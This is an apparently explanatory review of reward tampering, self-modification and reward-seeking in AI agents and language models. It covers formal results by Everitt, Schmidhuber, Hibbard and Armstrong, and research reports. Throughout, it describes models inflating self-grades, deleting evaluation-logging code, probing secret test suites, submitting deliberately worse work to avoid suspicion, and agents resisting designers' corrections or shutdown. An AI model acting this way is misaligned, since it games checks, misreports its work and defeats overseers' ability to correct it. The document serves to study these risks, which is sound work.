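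Mistral also inflated its grades on arithmetic, yet it still got 75% of the answers right. Perhaps it could already do the arithmetic and nothing in training pushed it to answer differently. Once a model always gives itself a grade of 1, every reward equals the running average and the training program stops changing the model. A chess agent that keeps its old habits after installing the constant function would go on playing well for a similar reason. Africa and Ting take the result as a sign that capable models may treat correct answers and inflated grades as two sources of reward that add up. But the reward in this condition is the grade alone, so a correct answer earns more only if the model grades it higher.

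### A proof that the highest grade wins

Africa and Ting predicted grade inflation from a lemma that closely resembles the theorem about utility rewriting. Rewards run from 0 to 1. One action, always available, makes the observed reward 1, and honest work earns at most r per step on average, where r is less than 1. An agent that always takes the manipulating action gets the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ). An agent that does one step of honest work and then acts as well as possible gets at most

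r + γ/(1 − γ)

The first total is larger by at least 1 − r, so honest work is never optimal. If γ is 0.9 and r is 0.6, the totals are 10 and 9.6. A chess agent that rewrites itself at once also gets 10, and one that waits a step gets 9.6.

In both proofs, a policy that ignores the task reaches the maximum. The lemma holds even for an agent that cares only about the next step, and the preference is strict because r is below 1.

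The analogy is limited because a self-grading model chooses only its grade, while the rule that converts the grade into reward stays fixed throughout training. Inflating a grade is closer to overwriting the score than to rewriting the utility function, and it affects only one reward. A current-utility agent whose utility is its latest reward would also give itself the top grade, so the experiment cannot distinguish it from a hedonistic agent.

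The models also did not need to work out the plan that is optimal according to the lemma. Their prompts were identical whether or not the grade counted, so they could not have learned from the prompts that it did. High grades became common because training reinforced them. Within 500 rounds, training on summaries came close to the endpoint that the lemma predicts.

Breaking the link between grade and reward removed this pressure. Africa and Ting warn that a model that understands its situation could still inflate its grades to influence whether people trust or deploy it. Their experiment doesn't test for that, and larger models might be more or less prone to inflating their grades.

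### Rewarding the answer but not the grade

A later experiment removed the direct reward for naming a high number. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, mostly on questions about itself and on moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model chose a reward for it from 0 to 9, without any criteria. The answer received that reward, but the reply containing the number earned reward only for being valid. In half of the 60 runs, the question also included a statement that the model was in training and could use the chance to shape itself.

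The training method, GRPO, compared 16 answers to each prompt and reinforced those with above-average rewards. If the model gave every answer a 9, the answers would tie and the ratings would have no effect on training. When the ratings differed, training favoured answers that led the model to pick a high number afterwards. In one run, the model learned to put the praise in the answer itself, which announced a "full Band 10/10". In other runs, it began to claim feelings, profess loyalty to the Party or write strings of hyphenated words. All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they all ended somewhat differently.

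This experiment is closer to a hedonistic agent than the self-grading experiment is, because the model rates its own answers. Training that changes its answers can also change its standards, which it then uses to rate its next answers. But each GRPO update uses only the present ratings and does not account for how the standards might change later, so any drift towards easier standards is unplanned. Zhong calls the work a toy project and did not test which design choices mattered.

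### Agents that interfered with their evaluation

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a program that edits its own code. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which requires a proof that an edit will help, but it relies on test scores instead. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the program keeps an archive of coding agents and grows a tree of new ones from them to explore many lines of development in parallel.

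In one case study, the developers wanted the agents to stop pretending to have used software tools. Their program logged a special marker whenever a tool really ran. If the marker appeared in text the model wrote, the model had imitated a tool call, and the agent lost marks. One agent scored highly by deleting the code that logged the markers, although it had been told not to change them. The check could then no longer detect fake tool calls, but the agent still made them. Another agent reduced the problem somewhat without such a trick.

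The deletion removed the evidence that the scoring rule needed without changing the rule or a goal, so it is a case of what Everitt and colleagues call RF-input tampering. The developers hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification, and found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see those functions. Hiding them is an awkward safeguard, though, for an agent whose job is to understand and improve its own code.

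Language models can learn similar tricks in training. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports on four games with built-in loopholes. In one game, a model could tamper with its reward, and in another, it could evaluate itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes, although nobody had instructed them to.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects cases from much larger models. When the evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a secret test suite. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect one "would look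 suspicious if anyone checks". An agent that could install the constant function would have no reason to submit a worse solution, because nobody else would be scoring its work.

Højmark and colleagues also warn that a system that cares about its grade might eventually try to seize the reward process, and cite a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues. But cheating alone does not show that a system cares about its grade. A model may have learned to skip difficult tests as a narrow habit, without reasoning about how it will be graded. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models as routinely taking unintended actions to score well, though still somewhat incoherently.

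### Whether training makes reward the goal

The rewriting theorem assumes that the agent maximises its value function, but training does not guarantee this. In reinforcement learning, the training program uses a number, the reward, to adjust the model's parameters, and the model need not receive that number as a percept. Højmark and colleagues credit Turner (2022) with the point that a model can reliably act in ways that earn high reward without having any concept of reward.

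Suppose training shifts a chess program towards the moves that preceded wins. The program may learn excellent habits without acquiring anything like a wish for reward. If it came across the command "return 1", it would have no special reason to submit it. The lack of such a wish protects against a rewrite that the agent would have to foresee, but not against one it finds by accident during training. If the program once submitted the command and its reward rose, training would reinforce that move like any other, whether or not the program had a concept of reward.

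Training can also spread traits that the reward does not measure. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this with a small simulated policy. The reward depended only on the quality of each action, but some actions also had a trait correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. If no action had the trait to begin with, training could not produce it.

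The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, tracked these changes closely. In a simple form, it is

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(w, z)

Here z is 1 for an action with the trait and 0 for one without, w is the factor by which training multiplies the action's probability, and Cov, the covariance, measures how much z and w vary together. For example, suppose a chess model mentions its grader before 70% of its good moves and 30% of its bad ones. If half of its moves are good, it mentions the grader before half of all its moves. Training then raises the share of good moves to 80% without rewarding the mentions, so w is 1.6 for good moves and 0.4 for bad ones. The covariance is 0.12, so mentions of the grader rise from 50% to 62% of moves.

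If thinking about the grader correlates with high reward for any reason, it will become more common during training, so its spread does not prove that it caused the reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, introduces a framework for separating the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and tests it on several models and training methods. The measurements are meant to give researchers a shared basis for comparing and testing qualitative arguments about which traits training favours.

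One of those arguments is that reward-seeking should be common because it is a simple goal that leads directly to reward. A model with another goal would first have to work out that pleasing the grader serves that goal. But Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that the same considerations favour other motives for doing well in training, so a model could look like a reward-seeker while pursuing something closely related to reward instead.

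Another argument is that varied training favours reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards helps on nearly every kind of task, while a narrower habit helps only on the kind it suits. *Physics of RL* studies this in a mathematical toy model where reward-seeking reasoning starts out rare. More varied training makes this reasoning more likely to take over, however small its initial probability. When variety is plotted against initial probability on logarithmic scales, the boundary between reward-seeking taking over and failing to do so is roughly a straight line. Each further tenfold cut in the initial probability therefore requires the variety of training to grow by some fixed factor, not necessarily ten, for reward-seeking to take over. The framework of van der Weij and colleagues likewise predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies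 that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

These arguments predict when reward-seeking should emerge, but reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that tries to please its grader acts the same as one that tries to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that these beliefs cause its behaviour.

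They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, manuals and meeting transcripts, and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy read that the grader prefers one programming style and that the developer's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. If R is how often a copy uses the first style, the measure is

R(when the grader prefers it) − R(when the leadership prefers it)

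A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The experiment needs an opposing authority because, in early trials, models that learned only what one authority wanted tended to infer that the others wanted it too. A model could therefore follow the grader's preferences to please its users.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, it identified the correct authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader instead. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the model already favoured the grader before they trained it.

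They then examined four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, the leadership and an invented European law. Its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little, which counts against the explanation that later versions had just absorbed the documents better. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

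In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version broke its promise about as often before it had read any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, also produced a small gap early in training and a large one late.

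Models that had learned to cheat on tests showed a similar pattern. In one choice of programming style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap was only 2 points for the original and 15 for the version trained to cheat.

The motive also appears openly in some models' written reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* gives an example in which a late version of o3 had to produce a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about this and answered 4. In other models, such reasoning may not be written out. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes,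 even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Anthropic also suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. So at least one model was using its concept of a grader to earn reward, which Turner's argument allows but does not require.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had themselves seen large differences between models, so their result for o3 may still hold, but it is unsafe to assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

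Even a clear reward-seeker may differ from a hedonistic agent. The late version of o3 did whatever it believed the current grader would reward, much as a hedonistic agent serves whichever utility function it will hold. But the test gave it no chance to replace the grader with an easier one. A chess program that switches to checkers when it learns that its grader now rewards checkers, but never touches the grader, would get the same result on this test as one that would rewrite the grader at the first opportunity. The test also does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal from modification. The second kind would have a reason to refuse the constant function.

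## Scoring the future with the current utility function

A chess agent that scores futures with its current utility function won't replace that function with "return 1", because it judges the edit by the chess rewards that would follow. Suppose play after the edit would earn 0.1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent then values the edit at 1 and honest play at 6. A hedonistic agent values the edit at 10 because it scores the future with the rewritten function, which returns 1 at every step.

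Delaying the rewrite does not make it worthwhile. Playing honestly for n steps and then installing the constant function is worth 6 − 5 × 0.9ⁿ, which is about 4.3 for a delay of ten steps and stays below 6 however long the agent waits. The agent will still edit itself if the edit improves its chess. For example, it will install a patch that speeds up its calculations and raises its average reward to 0.7, because doing so is worth 7.

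In their 2016 paper, Everitt and colleagues define the value function of this agent as

Vₜ(π, h) = Qₜ(ha), where a is the action that π prescribes after h

Qₜ(ha) = E[ uₜ(hae) + γ × Vₜ(πₖ₊₁, hae) ]

t is the step at which the agent is planning, and k is the step in the imagined future at which it takes action a. As the agent looks further ahead, k increases but t stays the same, so the agent scores every step with uₜ. The policy πₖ₊₁ is the one the agent will have after action a, including any edit that a makes. Q doesn't need a separate policy argument because the action determines which policy comes next.

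Suppose the agent expects to earn 0.5 at each of the next two steps if it keeps the chess function, for a total of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. It foresees that if it installs the capture function with its first move, it will choose its second move to win pieces, which might earn only 0.3 by the chess function. That plan is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.77, so the agent rejects it. An ignorant agent expects to make the same second move either way, so it values both plans at 0.95.

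### Why later versions of the agent also act well

Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that a current-utility agent performs well according to its initial utility function, because its value function is the expected total of that utility. It is less obvious that the agent's later versions will also perform well by that standard. After an edit, a different policy chooses the actions, including any further edits, and that policy may have been built to serve another goal.

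Theorem 16 deals with this. Suppose the initial policy, π₁, is optimal by the current-utility value function. Then at every later step, whatever percepts have arrived, the policy πₜ that is in control by then satisfies

Q₁(h πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h π₁(h))

By the initial utility function, the action that πₜ takes is as good as the one π₁ would have taken.

The proof is by induction. At the first step, π₁ is in control and acts optimally by assumption. Now suppose that the policy at step t also acts optimally by the initial utility function. It chooses a move and a successor, πₜ₊₁. If πₜ₊₁ would act suboptimally after some percept, the agent could have paired the same move with π₁ instead. The move would have the same effects, because utilities and beliefs do not depend on edits. After every percept, π₁ does at least as well as πₜ₊₁, and after that one it does better. Every percept has some chance of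 occurring, so the pair with π₁ has a higher expected value. This contradicts the assumption that the policy at step t acts optimally, so πₜ₊₁ must act optimally too.

Suppose a new program plays perfectly except when the opponent sacrifices a queen, which the agent expects one time in a hundred. After a sacrifice, the new program's play is worth 1 instead of 6. Installing it lowers expected utility by 0.9 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.045. An agent that always takes the best action will reject the program even though the loss is small.

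Everitt and colleagues state the theorem for policy edits, but it also covers goal edits. When a current-utility agent plans, it never uses a new utility function to score futures. The new function matters only because it changes what the agent will do later, so the agent can treat a goal edit as another way of choosing a policy.

### What "essentially non-modifying" and "on-policy" mean

Everitt and colleagues call all optimal policies of a current-utility agent "essentially non-modifying". The agent may edit itself, but no edit makes its actions worse as measured by its initial utility function.

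The theorem protects the agent's behaviour but not the text of its utility function. If the chess agent's program breaks ties by keeping its old moves and making no further edits, the agent will go on playing good chess under the constant function, even though its original goal is gone. A current-utility agent that foresees this has no objection to installing that function.

The result also holds only "on-policy", meaning for the actions the agent actually takes. Suppose the agent never opens with its rook's pawn. Its successor may then play terribly in games that begin that way, because its moves in those games have no effect on the agent's expected utility. The guarantee covers every sequence of percepts, so it holds even against an unusual opponent, but it might not hold if a fault made the agent open with its rook's pawn.

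### The Gödel machine

The idea of judging edits by the present goal is older than the theorem. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that runs two processes side by side. One acts in the world, and the other searches for proofs about the program's own code. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the utility function u and whatever the designer knows about the environment. The machine carries out a rewrite only when it has proved that

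u(switch to the new code now) > u(continue with the present code)

The same u appears on both sides. The value of continuing with the present code includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof shows that switching now is better than waiting. The value of switching takes into account everything the new code will do, including its own later rewrites, so a rewrite that leads to a disaster three rewrites later has a low value on the left and should fail the test.

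Schmidhuber explains that the machine could not adopt a "bogus" utility function that promises big rewards in the near future, because it would first have to prove that the change is useful according to its present function. In the chess case, it would have to prove that 1 is greater than 6.

The rule does not protect anything else about the machine. If the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs.

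Requiring a proof makes the machine cautious, but it also rules out some useful rewrites. Some have no proof within the machine's axioms, and others have proofs that are too long to find in time. The current-utility agent of the 2016 paper computes expected values directly and needs no proof. However, that agent has unlimited computing power, so the comparison is not quite fair to Schmidhuber's design.

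Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed rule, with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine rewrites itself once it has proved that the change will do no harm. This rule lets it make edits that neither help nor harm, as Theorem 16 allows.

### What the theorem adds to Hibbard's result

Hibbard asked whether an agent that has no reason to use a delusion box might replace its utility function with one that gives it a reason. Proposition 4 of *Model-based Utility Functions* rules this out under three assumptions: the discount factor is constant, the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and the agent changes its policy only when the new policy is strictly better.

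If a replacement policy were strictly better on average, it would have to be strictly better after at least one percept. But after that percept, the original policy already picks the best available combination of action and successor. So no replacement can be strictly better, and the agent keeps the policy it has.

Hibbard borrowed from the Gödel machine the strict-improvement rule, which allows an agent to modify itself only for a strict gain. He defended it by asking why an agent would go to the effort of modifying itself for no gain. Everitt and colleagues point out that Proposition 4 also holds for ignorant agents. An ignorant agent sees no difference between edits, so the rule stops it from making any. The proposition therefore covers both an agent that refuses "return 1" because it foresees bad chess and one that has no preference about submitting it.

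Theorem 16 holds without the rule. The agent may break ties in any way, and its foresight is enough to exclude harmful edits. A designer could still add Hibbard's rule as a second safeguard, since it has almost no downside. But the rule works only for edits that the agent recognises as edits, so it would not stop a rover from damaging its computer on a rock.

### Agents that are only nearly optimal

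The agent in the queen-sacrifice example rejects the faulty program to avoid a loss of 0.045. An agent that tolerates errors of up to 0.05 might install it. Tětek and colleagues study agents with such a margin of error, ε. Setting ε to 0 in their analysis gives Theorem 16, with a simpler proof than the original.

Because of discounting, the loss this margin allows grows with the delay, and it grows faster for a more impatient agent, which has a lower γ. When ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, everything the agent could earn is at risk by step 67. This happens by step 9 when γ is 0.5, and by about step 918 when γ is 0.99.

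A rare percept can have the same effect as a long delay. Suppose an edit would leave the agent with nothing after a percept to which it assigns a probability of 0.001. If its future would otherwise be worth the full 10, the edit lowers its expected utility by 0.9 × 0.001 × 10 = 0.009. This is within a margin of 0.01, and the same is true of a smaller margin if the percept is rare enough.

Mistakes in the agent's knowledge do not build up over time, so they do much less damage. With γ at 0.9, a perfect optimiser loses at most 0.2 out of 10 if its utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step, and at most about 1.65 if its probabilities are wrong by at most 0.01.

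How much the growing loss matters depends on why the agent discounts. A designer who cares less about the distant future loses at most ε by that standard. But designers may use discounting because long-term planning takes too much computation, and they may care about step 67 as much as step 1. Tětek and colleagues think the second case is more likely, and they consider self-modification a serious problem for such designers.

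By one of the inequalities that Tětek and colleagues derive, restoring the initial policy wherever it is still within ε of the best loses at most ε and may gain a great deal. A designer could therefore keep a copy of the original program and restore it from time to time. Tětek and colleagues don't include this kind of human correction, and an agent whose goal has changed would have a reason to prevent it. Telling the agent that it makes mistakes might not help either, because its reasoning about them would be subject to the same errors.

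### The same remedy for reward functions

Everitt and colleagues (2021) restate the remedy in terms of reinforcement learning. Under what they call "current-RF optimization", the agent maximises Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), which scores every future state with the reward function the agent has when it plans. The agent cannot improve its score by changing Θₖ, because that function was already in place when it began to choose.

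It can still change the reward functions that come later. To show that it will only want to preserve them, Everitt and colleagues need three assumptions:

| Assumption | Meaning | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Private | The installed reward function does not directly affect the world | The agent changes it to impress someone who can read it |
| Uninformative | Installed reward functions give no information about how the world will develop | The agent changes one to learn something from the user's reaction |
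| State-based | The reward for a state does not depend on which reward function is installed at that time | The agent changes the function because the present one rewards the change itself |

An agent's goal is not private if others can read its program. Suppose opponents refuse to play a chess agent that cares only about winning, so it earns nothing. They would play an agent that also values draws, and that agent would earn 0.4 per step as scored by the original agent's utility function. Changing the goal is then worth 4 and keeping it is worth 0, so even an agent that judges futures by its current utility function changes its goal. Everitt and colleagues mention agents that might change their goals to convince others that they will cooperate.

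The other two assumptions can also fail. A user might restore the reward function only when a new delivery of diamonds is due. The agent could then damage the function to find out whether a delivery is coming. Omohundro's agent, which wants its stored utility function to be zero, violates the state-based assumption, as would a reward function that punishes edits. Everitt and colleagues expect the assumptions will often hold only partly, so designers must judge case by case how much the failures matter.

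If all three hold, an agent that foresees its own changes can have only one instrumental goal for its reward function, which is to preserve it. An instrumental goal is something the agent pursues as a means to reward. As in Theorem 16, "preserve" allows the agent to accept a new function if every policy that is best under the new one is also best under the old one. For example, the new function could rank two chess moves that the old one rated equally.

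### Three agents among rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare the designs in their grid of rocks and diamonds, where the initial reward function wrongly favours rocks. The reward function is corrected if the agent visits the user, and the agent can also change it using two tiles.

The standard agent again sets both rewards to +1 and gathers everything. The current-utility agent scores all futures by the initial function. It predicts that visiting the user would make it gather diamonds later, which would lower its score under that function, so it avoids the user and the tiles and gathers rocks.

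The ignorant agent plans as if its reward function will never change, so it sets out to gather rocks and has no reason to detour around the user. Once the visit has corrected its reward function, it makes a new plan and gathers diamonds, as the user intended.

With one rock and one diamond available, the reward per step at the end is:

| Agent | In the goal area | Reward the agent receives | By the initial function | By the user's intended function |
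|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Rock and diamond | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Current-utility | Rock | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Ignorant | Diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |

By the user's standard, the current-utility agent does worst, even though it is the only one certain to defend its reward function. The standard agent at least delivers the diamond along with the rock. How useful it is to protect a reward function depends on how good the function is, and the one in this example is wrong from the start.

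The ignorant agent gets the best result, but it can show what Everitt and colleagues call time-inconsistency. It may spend many steps pushing rocks into the goal area, then meet the user and spend many more removing them to make room for diamonds. An agent that foresees the change would avoid this wasted work, but in this grid it does so by avoiding the correction.

### How an ignorant agent rewrites itself by accident

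The ignorant agent has no motive to change its reward function or to prevent a change. It scores every future state with its present function and assumes that this function will guide all its later actions, so it expects a change to the installed function to make no difference. This claim needs only the private and state-based assumptions, because the agent plans as if its later versions will not use the installed function at all.

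This indifference is dangerous when a change lies in the agent's way. Suppose one of the tiles is on the shortest route to a rock. Going around it takes one extra step, and the agent sees no benefit in that, so it walks over the tile and flips its own reward. In the chess game, the agent values "return 1" at 6 if it expects to go on playing as before, although the true value by its present function is 1. Any small advantage to submitting the command would then be enough to make the agent submit it.

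Everitt and colleagues give self-damage as the main risk for this type of agent. Knowing about self-modification does not remove the risk by itself, because an agent could accurately model how edits work and still maximise a value function that leaves out their effect on its later choices.

Some common learning methods may already have this property. Q-learning estimates the value of an action from the reward that follows plus the discounted value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it. SARSA, a close relative, uses the next action the agent actually takes. Suppose a chess move earns no reward and leads to a position where the best continuation is worth 6, but a correction makes the agent choose one worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, Q-learning pushes its estimate for the first move towards 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and SARSA towards 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The SARSA agent therefore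 learns to avoid positions where people correct it. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists this feature of Q-learning as one way to make an agent accept shutdown or changes to its software.

But Q-learning does not prevent tampering on its own, because the agent still has an incentive to use a switch that raises its reward. To behave like the ignorant agent in the grid, it would also have to score outcomes with its present reward function. It would then have to plan for a future in which nobody ever corrects it, which may not match anything it experiences in training. Everitt and colleagues warn that this may limit how designers can train it.

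The current-utility agent is the better design if the main danger is an accident that damages the reward function, while the ignorant agent is better if the user is likely to need to change that function.

### The price of keeping a goal

A current-utility agent resists its designer's corrections for the same reason that it refuses "return 1". Suppose the designer wants the chess agent to play more entertaining games, and the change would lower the agent's value by its present function from 6 to 4. The agent would go without reward for up to three steps to prevent the change if γ is 0.9, and for up to 40 if γ is 0.99. It may understand that the designer wants the new function, but its present function gives no weight to that.

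According to *The Veto Variable*, the possibility of human override is a drawback for an agent that regards its goal as settled, while an agent that is unsure of its goal may prefer to defer. Another approach adds a term to the utility function so that the agent gains nothing by influencing whether a correction happens. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) tested such a term in a simulated toy universe, where the agent lobbied to change when people would press a button only if the term was left out. A proof extends the result to a large set of other simulated worlds, but the agent still predicts when the button will be pressed, and this prediction affects its actions in some unusual cases.

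The agent may also edit away its exploration. An agent that believes an unfamiliar opening is bad may never try it and so never learn that it is good. Designers often address this by making the agent act at random now and then. If the chess agent makes a random move once every 20 steps and earns nothing on that step, the value of honest play falls from 6 to 5.7. The agent can gain 0.3 by deleting the code that makes random moves. This is the right decision given its present beliefs, but if the untried opening would in fact earn 0.8 per step, the agent gives up a future worth 8.

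Theorem 16 assumes that the agent's initial policy is already optimal by its own beliefs. A policy with deliberate random moves isn't optimal in this sense, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep exploring. Everitt and colleagues therefore expect that a current-utility agent may turn itself into one that doesn't explore.

The agent can still learn about the world, because the policy it follows already includes updating its beliefs from past observations. Hibbard noticed that Proposition 4 might seem to imply that an agent will never improve its predictions, since its present beliefs cannot show that different ones would be more accurate. But the agent can update its beliefs from past observations without choosing new ones by looking ahead.

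An agent that scores futures with its current utility function has reason to resist learning what to value if each lesson replaces that function. Suppose the chess agent starts with a rough goal, and its designer plans to improve the goal after every game. The agent judges each improvement by the rough goal and counts it as a loss, so it would rather stop the lessons. The designer can avoid this by giving the agent a fixed goal that it is uncertain about from the beginning, so that lessons teach it about the goal instead of replacing the goal.

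Højmark and Newman (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model occasionally considers, without prompting, that training may reinforce its present actions and so affect later versions. In the examples they found at Apollo Research, the model seemed to believe that it was protecting goals its developers wanted. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, so it need not have begun with a settled goal. But they warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training so that it keeps those goals afterward.

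## Agents that must learn their utility function

A designer who cannot write down the right goal may want the agent to learn it from people. A current-utility agent resists lessons that would replace its utility function, but an agent that judges futures by whichever function it ends up with has a reason to steer the lessons towards a goal that is easy to satisfy.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) uses an example agent to show both problems. The agent is unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and considers the two goals equally likely to be right. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also first ask its programmer which goal is right, and it will fully adopt the answer. If it doesn't ask, its best option is to cause three deaths, which has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

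Suppose the agent judges by its present, evenly divided values. If the programmer says "cake", it will bake one cake, worth 0.5. If the programmer says "death", it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, and the agent prefers not to ask.

If the agent instead judges by the values it will have after the answer, hearing "cake" leads to one cake, worth 1, and hearing "death" leads to three deaths, worth 3. Asking is then worth 2 on average, so the agent asks as long as it cannot predict the answer. Once it has worked out that the programmer will say "cake", asking is worth 1 and staying ignorant is worth 1.5, so it avoids the question. If it could bake three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some utility to hear "cake".

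### Asking a parent about a career

A hedonistic agent chooses its next utility function directly, while a learning agent may be able to choose only the evidence that will determine its function. That can still be enough to steer the learning process towards an easier goal, which is called rigging.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child adopts the answer as its reward function. Banking is easier, so the child will earn 10 if it ends up with the banker function and 1 if it ends up with the doctor function. The value of a policy π is

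V(π) = Σ P(h | π) × P(R | h) × R(h)

where the sum covers all histories h and reward functions R. P(R | h) is the learning process. It gives the probability that R is the right reward function after history h. Here, it is 1 for the career that the parent names and 0 for the other.

Whether the child can rig this process depends on what it believes about its parents:

| What the child believes | Expected reward function if it asks the mother | If it asks the father | Learning process |
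|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Half banker, half doctor | The same | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | The same | Uninfluenceable |

A child that knows its parents disagree about its career can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. It asks the mother, because asking her is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1.

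A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on which world the agent is in, so that its observations are merely evidence about that world. If μ stands for a possible world, then

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where the sum covers all worlds. To find the probability that the agent expects to give R in the end, average this over the histories that policy π might produce:

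Σ P(h | π) × P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ)

An agent may expect to learn which world it is in, but the average of its possible later beliefs must equal its present belief, whichever policy it follows. The expected reward function therefore cannot depend on the policy. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the expected reward function is independent of the policy after every history.

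A process can meet the condition and still be influenceable, as when the parents answer independently. In a world where the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the child becomes certain that banker is right if it asks the mother, or that doctor is right if it asks the father. No single fact about that world could justify both conclusions, so the child's choice still helps to determine its goal.

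### Why an unriggable process is not enough

The child gains nothing from this influence, because asking either parent is worth 5.5 on average. But an agent that can match its goal to its circumstances may gain a great deal. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides which side an agent will play in a game of chess. Its reward function normally favours the side it plays, but before the toss it can choose to be rewarded when that side loses instead.

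The coin is fair, so the agent is equally likely to end up with either reward function whether or not it chooses the reversal, which makes the process unriggable. But because losing on purpose is much easier than winning, the reversal raises the agent's expected reward. If honest play would earn 0.6 per game, the reversal raises this to nearly 1, and the agent does the opposite of what its designer intended.

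Armstrong had found a similar gap in 2015. Suppose the undecided agent can make either three of whichever is easy, cakes or deaths, or one of whichever is hard, but doesn't yet know which is which. It expects to make three of the easy one, worth 1.5 on average because cake and death are equally likely to be the right goal. Now suppose a reliable source is about to reveal that the right goal is the hard one. The agent would then make only one, worth 1, so it would rather not hear this. The news would still leave cake and death equally likely to be right, so a condition on the overall probabilities does not detect the problem.

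Armstrong's stronger condition requires the expected probability of each goal to stay the same given any fact. The reversal in the chess game violates it because, given that the agent plays white, a reward for white winning has probability 1 without the reversal and 0 with it. Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that satisfies this condition, and suspected that it might be too strict to be useful.

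Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same best policies, provided that the set of possible worlds is large enough. This is only limited reassurance, because the result also applies to the chess agent. An uninfluenceable process prevents the agent from changing its goal, but the goal may not be sensible, since the counterpart can assign strange goals to some worlds. In the career example, if both parents would say banker, the right function under the counterpart is 1.5 times the banker function minus half the doctor function.

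### Accepting a certain loss

A riggable process can make an agent choose an action that is worse by every goal it might adopt. Suppose again that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and that asking the mother now lowers utility by 1 whichever function is right.

| Reward function used | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Banker | 9 | 10 |
| Doctor | 0 | 1 |
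| The one the child ends up with | 9 | 1 |

The child asks the mother, although asking the father scores higher under both functions. It makes this mistake because it compares 9 on one scale with 1 on another. A hedonistic agent does the same when it compares the value of chess under the chess function with its value under the constant function.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind. For every riggable process, some replacement set of candidate reward functions would make the agent accept such a loss. A riggable agent may therefore avoid these losses with its actual reward functions, but its learning process alone does not guarantee that it will.

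### The career choice in a gridworld

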